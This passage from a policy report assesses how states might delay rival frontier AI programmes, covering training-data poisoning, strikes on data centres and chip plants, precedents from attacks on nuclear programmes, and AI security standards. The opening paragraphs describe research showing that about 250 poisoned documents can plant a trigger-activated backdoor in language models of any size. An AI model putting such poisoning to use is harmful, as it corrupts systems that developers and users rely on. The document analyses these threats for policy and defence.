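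A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The team judged success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled output, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

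They found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also found it in fine-tuning, the later stage when developers adapt a trained model to a task. There, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

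The finding is good evidence against the idea that the volume of training data protects a model, but much weaker evidence that poisoning could delay a frontier programme. These attacks were designed to leave the model working normally until someone used the trigger, so the backdoor itself does not slow training. It causes a delay only if the developer discovers it and retrains the model, or if the saboteur triggers it at a damaging moment. To slow a programme directly, a saboteur would have to make the model worse at ordinary work, and the experiments did not test attacks of that kind.

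Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier results on this as inconclusive. In their own experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They note that more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned examples. They also assumed that the attacker had already got the poisoned documents into the training set, whereas a real saboteur would have to get them past any filtering the developer uses.

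Help Net Security goes too far in concluding from this research that contaminating a rival's training data is a low-cost method of sabotage. Writing 250 documents costs little, but they might not harm a rival's programme. The article describes a model of AI as national power by Maryland and Sandia researchers, who left poisoning for later work. Their model is also qualitative, so it cannot be used to estimate how many months an attack would delay a programme.

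### How exposed are American data centres?

The most alarming public estimate for physical attack comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the American firm Gladstone AI. Over 12 months, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and data centre executives. In November 2024 they toured a large AI data centre with a team of former special forces operators to see how an attacker would view it.

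One operator estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of such a site, if the attackers already had the parts they needed. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." The report concludes that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. It adds that a cheap attack could delay an American superintelligence project by months or even years, because many critical components are on back-order for several years.

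These figures are somewhat uncertain because the cost comes from one unnamed operator and the repair time from one employee's spoken guess. Redactions hide the method, for good reason, so other engineers can't check whether it would work. The report also says that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack. Harris and Harris were arguing that the government should spend heavily to secure AI, which gave them a reason to emphasise the worst weaknesses they found. They could still be right, since an experienced attacker may well see in an afternoon what a company's security staff have missed for years.

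The report does not adequately show that damaging a building would delay an AI programme. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimate that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026. A $2 billion facility is about 0.3 per cent of that. Losing one would hardly affect the national total, but it could stop a particular training run if the developer had nowhere else to continue it. To do this, a saboteur would have to know which building the run depended on and attack it at the right time.

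The report's evidence on supply chains arguably matters more for delay. China makes many of the transformers, generators and other electrical parts that American data centres need, and some parts come only from Chinese companies. Harris and Harris say that investigators have found back-door electronics in Chinese-made transformers. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing every part. Moving production to the United States or its allies would take years.

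They also expect China to quietly slow deliveries and keep scarce parts for its own data centres. This would damage nothing, so it would not strictly be sabotage, but it could delay the builder as much as a broken transformer. The builder would also have trouble telling it apart from an ordinary shortage.

The tightest bottleneck in AI chip production may be packaging, the step that joins silicon to memory and other components to make a usable processor. Harris and Harris estimated in April 2025 that the Arizona factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, could produce enough silicon for about 11.5 million high-end processors a year if it made nothing else. But TSMC did almost all of its packaging in Taiwan. On those figures, losing the Taiwanese packaging plants would have stopped almost all of TSMC's supply of finished processors, even with the Arizona factory running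 at full capacity.

### The attacks on data centres in 2026

Two sets of attacks in 2026 offer a partial check on these estimates. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged; Help Net Security attributes this to debris from a drone that defenders had shot down. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls these the first deliberate physical attacks on private data centres in military history.

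The Indian newspaper Mint reports that the strikes damaged equipment, cut electricity supplies and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. In September, six months after the strikes, Amazon's cloud business said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

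This fits the Gladstone report's repair estimate of six months or more, although the weapons and circumstances were different. Customers who had a copy of their data elsewhere lost some time, but those without one may have lost their data for good. An AI developer without copies could similarly lose experiment records, unshared code, or the latest version of a half-trained model.

In one respect, the comparison makes AI developers look more resilient than they are. A company that runs a payment service can rent a few servers in another region and carry on, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of connected processors, and a saved copy of the model is of little immediate use without them. Unless the developer has a spare cluster of similar size, it must interrupt other work or wait.

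In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. Mint describes disruption to email, payments and navigation. Ukraine later hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The Yandex sites also housed three supercomputers with American-designed Nvidia A100 processors, which sanctions would make hard to replace. Russian law also limits backups abroad, which Ukrainian companies have used. It is too early to know how long Yandex will need to recover or whether it has permanently lost data.

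None of these attacks was an attempt to stop a frontier training run. The attackers were already at war, and they hit general computing sites that served banks, shops and ordinary internet users. Iran came closer to targeting an AI programme about a month after its first strikes, when it threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that belonged to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, but it did not carry out the threat. We can therefore learn a good deal from the attacks so far about how drones damage a building, but very little about how sabotage would affect an AI programme.

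The Russian case does suggest that the same damage can have different consequences for different builders. An American company that loses processors can order more, although it may have to wait, while a Russian company may have no lawful supplier. The $670 billion that makes a single site look unimportant is an American figure. A state with three large clusters and poor access to chips has much more to fear from three strikes.

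### A simulation of strikes on compute

A researcher whom Delaney mentored has tried to calculate the effect of much larger attacks on the American and Chinese programmes. The calculation covers kinetic strikes on compute but not attacks on researchers, data or software. It centres on effective compute, the amount of physical processing capacity multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. An algorithm that needs half the processing for the same result doubles effective compute without any new chips.

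The simulation starts with a target, the effective compute that a builder would need to train a superintelligent system. It takes the growth of global compute from a published forecast, and uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate how much compute each country has and how much of that is in the largest clusters. It assumes that the United States cuts off some of China's access to foreign chips, so that China's share falls from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the time of the strike. A model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates how quickly algorithms improve as compute grows. The researcher then removes some of the compute, recalculates when the builder reaches the target, and counts the difference as the delay.

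Attacks fall into three levels. The lightest hits either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain, and the medium one hits both at once. The heaviest also destroys new data centres as they open, first eliminating 90 per cent of the builder's compute and then 90 per cent of whatever it adds each month.

Attacking only data centres causes little delay, even if the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the country's compute, because the country adds more compute each year than it did the year before, and what it has today is soon a small part of the total. The maximum delay from attacking chip production is almost ten times as long, but such attacks work best early. By the time AI systems are powerful enough to frighten a rival into attacking, the country may already have most of the chips it needs.

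A simplified example shows why. Suppose a builder has 100 units of compute and its total doubles every year. If it loses 90 units, it has only 10, but it still adds 100 over the next year and 200 the year after. That brings it to 310 units, compared with 400 without the attack. The shortfall stays at 90 while the total keeps growing. Now suppose an attack on factories halts all new supply for two years, after which growth resumes where it left off. The table gives the delay in reaching three amounts of compute. All the figures are invented and leave out improvements in software.

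| Compute needed | 90% of data centre capacity destroyed | Factories halted for two years | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units (already installed) | 11 months | None | 35 months |
| 200 units | 6 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| 800 units | 2 months | 24 months | 26 months |

A builder that still needs eight times its present compute loses two months if its data centres are destroyed and two years if the chip factories are. An attack on the factories alone does not delay a builder that already has enough compute. This is why the medium attack in the simulation remains effective for longer but does not greatly lengthen the maximum delay. It destroys the chips the builder already has, so the builder depends on the factories again.

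The heaviest attack works much better than the others because it destroys most of the surviving factories' few chips once they reach a data centre. It would also amount to a long air campaign against a nuclear power. An attack on chip production alone would have few targets, since the world has ten or fewer of the most advanced chip-making and packaging plants. But the medium attack involves several dozen targets, some of which might need several hits. The researcher thinks such an operation would be enormously difficult for the United States and close to infeasible for China, which would have more to destroy and less ability to strike so far from home.

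In all these scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years. The researcher suggests that attacks in general would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. If that is right, kinetic attacks can give a worried state some time, but they cannot hold back a determined builder indefinitely.

The builder can recover even faster by pooling its surviving compute. In the simulation, the government takes 90 per cent of the compute left in the country and gives it to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. Customers would otherwise take up 37 per cent of the company's most advanced capacity. Pooling almost cancels the delay from the medium attack. After some of the lighter attacks, the leading company ends up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

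Suppose the leading company controls 25 of the country's 100 units of compute. If strikes destroy half of everything, 50 units survive, and pooling gives the company 45. If strikes destroy nine tenths, pooling gives it only 9. The attacker would have to destroy more than 72 per cent of the country's compute to leave the company with less than it had before. Hospitals, banks and other AI companies would lose the compute that the government takes.

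### Would the builder really recover so quickly?

The short delays depend first on rapid growth in compute. If the builder in the example expanded by 25 per cent a year instead of doubling, it would need nearly three years to replace its lost 90 units, not 11 months. The spending that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe supports the assumption of fast growth for the United States in 2026, but it doesn't show that the growth would continue after an attack. New data centres also need transformers and cooling equipment, and the back-orders that Harris and Harris report would get worse if dozens of damaged sites needed the same parts.

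The simulation assumes that construction continues after an attack. The researcher acknowledges that an attack would frighten off private investors and insurers, but argues that a government might take over the financing of anything important enough for an enemy to bomb. That is possible, but American companies' spending on compute clusters is already about 2 per cent of the country's GDP, and a government that had to replace most of it would be making a wartime commitment. Delaney gave the United States a 60 per cent chance of backing down at this point. Because the simulation covers only the case in which it carries on, the delay from an actual attack could be considerably longer.

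Software progress is harder to judge. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, a builder left with a tenth of its chips would regain its former effective compute in about three years and four months without buying any new ones. If efficiency doubled every six months, recovery would take half as long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many sites will eventually make large data centres unnecessary to advance AI beyond the present frontier. Saboteurs would then have no obvious buildings to target.

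An attack that reduced compute would also slow the software progress that is supposed to make up for the loss. Researchers need compute to test ideas for better algorithms and to run the AI systems that increasingly do some of the work. In the simulation, algorithms improve more slowly when there is less compute, but nobody knows how strong the link is. The three-year limit also assumes that AI is speeding up its own development by the time of the attack. If progress at that stage still depended on large, slow experiments, the limit could be too low.

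Nobody can identify the "last year before superintelligence" until afterwards. A saboteur that waits for clear evidence of danger may strike when the builder already has the chips it needs. Striking earlier would do more damage, but the saboteur would have to risk a war over a system that might be ten years away or never arrive. On these figures, a late attack loses much of its value even if it succeeds, so the earlier dispute about whether rivals would notice in time matters more.

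A saboteur also has to consider what it would do with the delay. China relies heavily on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes, so attacking Taiwan's factories would damage its own programme as well as the American one. The Gladstone report describes an option that would harm China less, and that several national security professionals thought realistic. China would first steal what it needed from a leading American laboratory, then sabotage the laboratory's work in ways it could deny while Chinese companies finished developing the AI. It would then need less than three years of delay, and a few months might be enough.

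## What happened when states attacked nuclear programmes?

Most attacks on nuclear programmes have caused delays that were short or hard to measure. Of the cases below, only Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 appears to have ended a programme. No state is known to have attacked a rival's frontier AI programme to slow it down, so these cases are the closest precedent. On several other occasions, a state planned an attack but did not carry it out, which is the result that a state building the technology wants from deterrence.

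| Attack | What it damaged | Delay | How the target adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, Norway, 1942–44 | Heavy-water plant and a ferry carrying its product | A few months after each successful attack on the plant | Repaired the plant, then tried to move the heavy water |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Reactor not yet in use | Disputed, from almost none to 15 years | Built a larger, secret programme |
| al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Reactor not yet in use | Apparently permanent | Bulldozed the remains |
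| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Disputed, from almost none to two years | Replaced the machines and added more |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Uranium enrichment plants | Disputed and not yet over | Kept inspectors out, with no visible repairs |

### Vemork

During the Second World War, German physicists needed heavy water for a reactor they were designing, and their only source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so fear of retaliation did not restrain them, but they still needed several attempts. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's survey of attacks that states carried out or considered, begins with a failed British commando raid in 1942. Norwegian saboteurs destroyed the equipment and the stock of heavy water in February 1943, but the Germans had the plant working again within months. Allied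 aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it that November, and it lost a few more months of production. Germany then tried to move the heavy water out by ferry, which saboteurs sank in early 1944.

German scientists were still far from a bomb when the war ended, so the attacks on the Vemork plant may not have changed the outcome. But Vemork recovered from a successful raid within months, even though Germany had no substitute for it. In AI, the Taiwanese factories that package advanced chips are a closer parallel to Vemork than any single data centre.

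### Osirak

Israel tried several covert methods before it bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* describes explosions in April 1979 that damaged the reactor's cores at a plant in France, and a false patent meant to mislead Arab researchers. Israeli agents may also have murdered three engineers working for Iraq. Iranian jets hit the reactor in September 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, but did only minor damage. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, mild sabotage to warn an AI builder that it has crossed a line. Israel's early sabotage did not stop Iraq, and Israel escalated to an air strike.

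Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Reiter thinks it caused no substantial delay, partly because Osirak was a poor source of plutonium. The CIA estimated that the reactor could produce 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Jeremy Tamsett, who argues that the raid worked, put the figure at 25. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed five years to produce enough for one on the CIA's estimate and less than three months on Tamsett's.

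Iraq would also have had to produce the plutonium in front of French technicians, who worked at the site continuously. To make one bomb, it would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, and France could have stopped supplying fuel once it noticed.

After the raid on Osirak, Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret. Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that international inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq built plants elsewhere.

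Tamsett's best argument is that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Without the reactor it had to enrich uranium, which he thinks proved too difficult. Reiter replies that by August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas) and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected them to produce enough material for a bomb once they were running, in 1993 or 1994. Iraqi scientists also had weapon design problems that would have delayed a plutonium bomb too.

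Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and accepts part of each case. She finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her evidence that the programme was drifting before the raid and that political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best".

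Reiter, by contrast, reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. Reiter's source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability is in doubt. Reiter notes that a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza came to think Hamza was exaggerating.

If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel provoked the weapons programme it was trying to prevent. But Iraq was also fighting Iran, which gave it another reason to want a bomb, so it might have expanded the work without Israel's attack. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme. The delay was useful to Israel largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait before his scientists had finished.

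### Al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to hide it from inspectors, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another. Syria did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders condemned the attack.

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) attributes Israel's success against the Iraqi and Syrian programmes partly to each being concentrated in one place. Both countries also depended on foreign suppliers, who could refuse to help again, as France did after the Osirak strike. A builder with many sites, its own engineers and a domestic supply of parts would be much harder to stop this way.

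The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked the United States to destroy the reactor. George W. Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy but declined because of the political consequences. In a passage from his memoir that Fuhrmann quotes, he explains that bombing a sovereign country without warning or justification "would create severe blowback". Israel had more to fear from a Syrian bomb and accepted that risk.

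### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that interfered with the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, while showing the operators normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Journalists and analysts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has formally admitted responsibility. In late 2009 and early 2010 Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz, and most analysts believe Stuxnet had damaged them.

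Estimates of how long the worm delayed Iran differ because they depend on what Iran would otherwise have achieved. American officials have estimated a year and a half to two years. Sceptics point out that Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, because Iran replaced the broken machines and got more out of the rest. Output might have been higher still without the worm, but nobody outside the programme knows how fast Iran could have expanded.

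Stuxnet is the nuclear case closest to covert degradation of an AI training run. The type of centrifuge Iran used often broke down anyway, so its engineers could blame the failures on poor parts or their own mistakes. The attackers lost much of this advantage once researchers published how the worm worked. Going by Braut-Hegghammer's account of Osirak, we would expect Iran to have pursued its programme with more determination afterwards. Iran did install thousands more centrifuges, but it had planned to expand before the attack.

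### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign that the United States joined. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* says that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. On 12 June Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, about that plant. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency reported that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

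Officials disagreed from the start about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, the Pentagon later said one to two years, and President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, used the same word about enrichment in written testimony to Congress in 2026, and said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).

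The IAEA's observations partly support her. According to AP's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no repair or reconstruction at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. Those plants had therefore been out of action for 16 months, longer than the leaked assessment suggested. But this delay doesn't show the effect of the first campaign alone, because the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Iran could also be working elsewhere, and Fakti.bg's *IAEA* reports that the agency cannot verify whether it has stopped enriching uranium.

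The uranium is also unaccounted for. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent needed for weapons. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, according to Fakti.bg's *IAEA warns about Iran*. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are unknown. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites. It told the agency that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while Trump was publicly threatening to attack again.

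The attackers thus damaged the plants but lost sight of much of the programme. Less than nine months after the first campaign, they went to war again. Trump said a major reason was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, although NDTV reports that most experts thought Iran was years away from having one. The administration also gave other reasons, including Iran's missiles and drones, so uncertainty about the uranium cannot fully explain the war. But attackers who cannot see what has survived have a reason to keep attacking, even if the first strike worked.

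Fear of retaliation did not prevent either campaign. Iran was able to strike back, and its drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf on the second day of the 2026 war. According to AP, Trump has argued that preventing a nuclear-armed Iran is worth higher fuel prices. In the saboteur's calculation, he valued the delay enough to accept a considerable loss.

### Why the United States did not attack China

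American leaders had considered a similar attack on China in the early 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct the debate from declassified documents. An adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the decade. Another official remembered him asking whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities. Kennedy evidently wanted an attack that was likely to work and that China could not trace.

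Kennedy's officials drew up contingency plans for air strikes, asked the Soviet Union about joint action, and discussed a raid by commandos from Taiwan. Fuhrmann adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said this was only talk, but Burr and Richelson show that Bundy passed the president's instructions to the CIA and held secret discussions with officials from Taiwan.

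The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused to cooperate, and acting alone would have been politically damaging. American intelligence analysts also wrongly assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and were startled when the test on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium. An attack aimed mainly at plutonium production could have left China able to build a uranium bomb. By then President Lyndon Johnson was also campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation.

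An unusual reason for restraint was a study that Robert Johnson, a State Department official, completed in late 1963. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not seriously threaten American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) quotes his prediction that the military problems would remain "much like those we face now", such as probing operations and low-level border wars. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably. The article's title overstates the study's influence, since the Soviet refusal and the election also mattered, and Bundy was still attracted to force after reading the case against it.

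Robert Johnson's argument lowered G, the value of delaying China's programme, rather than raising the expected losses from an attack. It relied little on Chinese defences or threats. An AI builder might benefit in the same way if analysts in the rival state concluded that their country could tolerate its programme.

In other cases the expected response mattered more. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a plan in the 1980s to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but her government called it off at the last minute, partly, Fuhrmann says, for fear of international condemnation. During the 1994 crisis over North Korea, the United States considered bombing the country's nuclear plants but settled for a diplomatic agreement, partly because it thought the military consequences of an attack would be too severe. General Gary Luck, whom Reiter quotes, warned that if the United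 States carried out an Osirak-style strike, the North Koreans "will be coming south". North Korea is the clearest case here in which a threat of retaliation helped to protect a programme, and it could make that threat without a nuclear arsenal.

### What the datasets add

Each case has several possible explanations. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines all known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked or seriously considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. It finds that states were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged.

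In the statistical model, previous violent conflict had a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, nearly three standard errors from zero. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, records that another team obtained the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't test whether the cases were classified correctly.

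Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from targeting nuclear programmes. This seems to conflict with the American decision on North Korea and the Indian decision on Kahuta. Part of the explanation may be that the dataset includes attacks that states seriously considered, so a government that planned an attack and then abandoned it for fear of retaliation still counts as a case. The study is therefore better evidence that the prospect of retaliation does not stop threatened governments from planning an attack than that it never changes their final decision. Governments too afraid of retaliation even to start planning would also be hard to find in the archives.

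A companion study by the same two political scientists examined the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less successful because they often missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American aircraft heavily damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants but missed others, and some survived because the United States did not know about them.

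The attacks that succeeded came well before the target was close to building a bomb. Similarly, in the simulation of attacks on AI programmes, strikes on chip factories worked best early on. But early attacks are the hardest to justify legally.

The war with Iran has since partly tested Fuhrmann and Kreps's views. In 2012 they thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, a year before the June 2025 campaign, which fits their view that previous conflict makes an attack more likely. They also warned that Iran might have undisclosed facilities, and the uninspected plant at Isfahan makes that concern look reasonable. But they expected Iran to be able to rebuild fairly quickly, and so far it has not visibly done so at the bombed sites.

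The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country in the early stages may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that is further along may respond as Iraq did, with a more expensive but more determined effort. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has influential people who want to continue, so an attack may accelerate its programme. Braut-Hegghammer offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, and she counts only three narrowly targeted attacks on nuclear infrastructure, at Vemork, Osirak and al-Kibar. If the hypothesis holds for AI, the American and Chinese programmes would be at the advanced end.

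### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI programmes are much larger than most of the nuclear programmes that states have attacked, and they are growing faster. Iraq's nuclear programme had cost $10 billion after its great expansion, a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies now spend on compute in a year. Israel could stop Syria's nuclear programme by destroying one reactor, but no single data centre matters as much to the American AI programme.

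Private ownership also spreads the work among competing companies, so an attack on one may let another take the lead. But private ownership would not necessarily protect the companies' buildings. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards when it was attacked, and Iraq bombed Iran's Bushehr power plant while German companies were helping to build it.

Iran's missing stockpile of enriched uranium is the nearest nuclear equivalent to a trained model whose data centre has been destroyed, because it is a finished product that may have outlasted the plants that made it. But unlike uranium, a model can be copied. An attacker who found the uranium could remove or bury it, while finding one copy of a model would be of little use if the builder had others. The nuclear comparison works better for chips and factories.

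The most likely adversaries in AI have nuclear weapons, unlike the targets in Fuhrmann and Kreps's data. Fuhrmann does list some cases in which states considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival's facilities. American officials discussed striking the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969, and Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona reactor after the Osirak raid. None of them attacked. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they came nowhere near it. These cases suggest that nuclear weapons encourage restraint, but there are few of them, and an attack would have come too late to stop the rival from getting the bomb. A state that expected its nuclear deterrent to be made useless by a rival's AI would have more to gain from attacking.

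In the peacetime strikes on reactors and enrichment plants, the attackers were also ahead of their targets. Israel, which is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, wanted to stop others from getting them, so a delay would preserve its advantage without further effort. A state that sabotages AI development may instead be behind its target. It would have to use the delay to catch up, and the target could retaliate with more advanced technology.

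## Can defences make sabotage not worth attempting?

Good defences can probably discourage cheap sabotage, such as hacking from abroad, but on their own they are unlikely to discourage a state willing to spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on an attack. A builder can try to keep the saboteur out, which mainly lowers the saboteur's chance of success (p). It can also try to catch tampering before it does much harm, or recover quickly afterwards, both of which lower the value of the delay to the saboteur (G).

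Defences that limit the damage from sabotage can make theft or hacking easier. Extra copies of a model speed up recovery, but they give a thief more places to steal it from. Spreading a training run across several sites makes a missile strike less damaging, but the sites then need connections that hackers can attack.

### RAND's five security levels

Most public discussion of AI security uses a scale from the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines each level by the attacker that the defences should stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the paper, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies.

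| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the same institutions |

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat the level 5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They claim only that defences at this level "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. A determined state would therefore still have some hope of success, even against a builder that reached level 5.

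The levels also measure protection against theft, not sabotage. RAND's 2024 report covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It left aside attacks on integrity, which alter the model, and attacks on availability, which put the model or its data centre out of use. Many defences against thieves also work against saboteurs, since both usually need access to the network, the building or the staff. But a laboratory could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the use of a data centre for a year if a drone hit the cooling plant.

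Leading developers appear to be well short of level 5, though the public evidence is thin. In a later report on protecting research ideas, RAND suggested that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a harsher finding from the 2025 Gladstone investigation, that neither laboratories nor data centres could stop a state from stealing a model. The two findings are compatible, because RAND's scale only includes state attackers from level 4. In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which alone would rule out the highest levels.

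Even the security standards for AI data centres are unfinished. NIST, the American standards agency, released the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) only in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats sites for training frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value and attract such capable attackers.

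### Keeping the saboteur out

The SL5 standard is a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force, which worked with security specialists from AI laboratories, government and data centre companies. It goes further than RAND's 2024 report by covering integrity and availability as well as theft. It would put the entire development network, including training, behind an air gap, with no connection to outside networks. The most sensitive models would be kept in enclaves inside this network, where computers run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed.

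An air gap leaves people and deliveries as the main ways in. Under the draft, companies would sort staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those with more access. Only people in the top tier could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Important operations on a model would also need two people's approval. If one in 100 of these people secretly worked for a rival and managers paired them at random, both members of a pair would be disloyal about once in 10,000 pairings. A rival with two agents would try to get them onto the same shift, so managers would have to keep changing the pairs.

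Companies cannot investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for level 5. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments help vet and monitor staff with access to sensitive AI systems. Strict vetting could also make a builder lose some of its best people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a large fraction of the top researchers on an American superintelligence project would necessarily be Chinese nationals.

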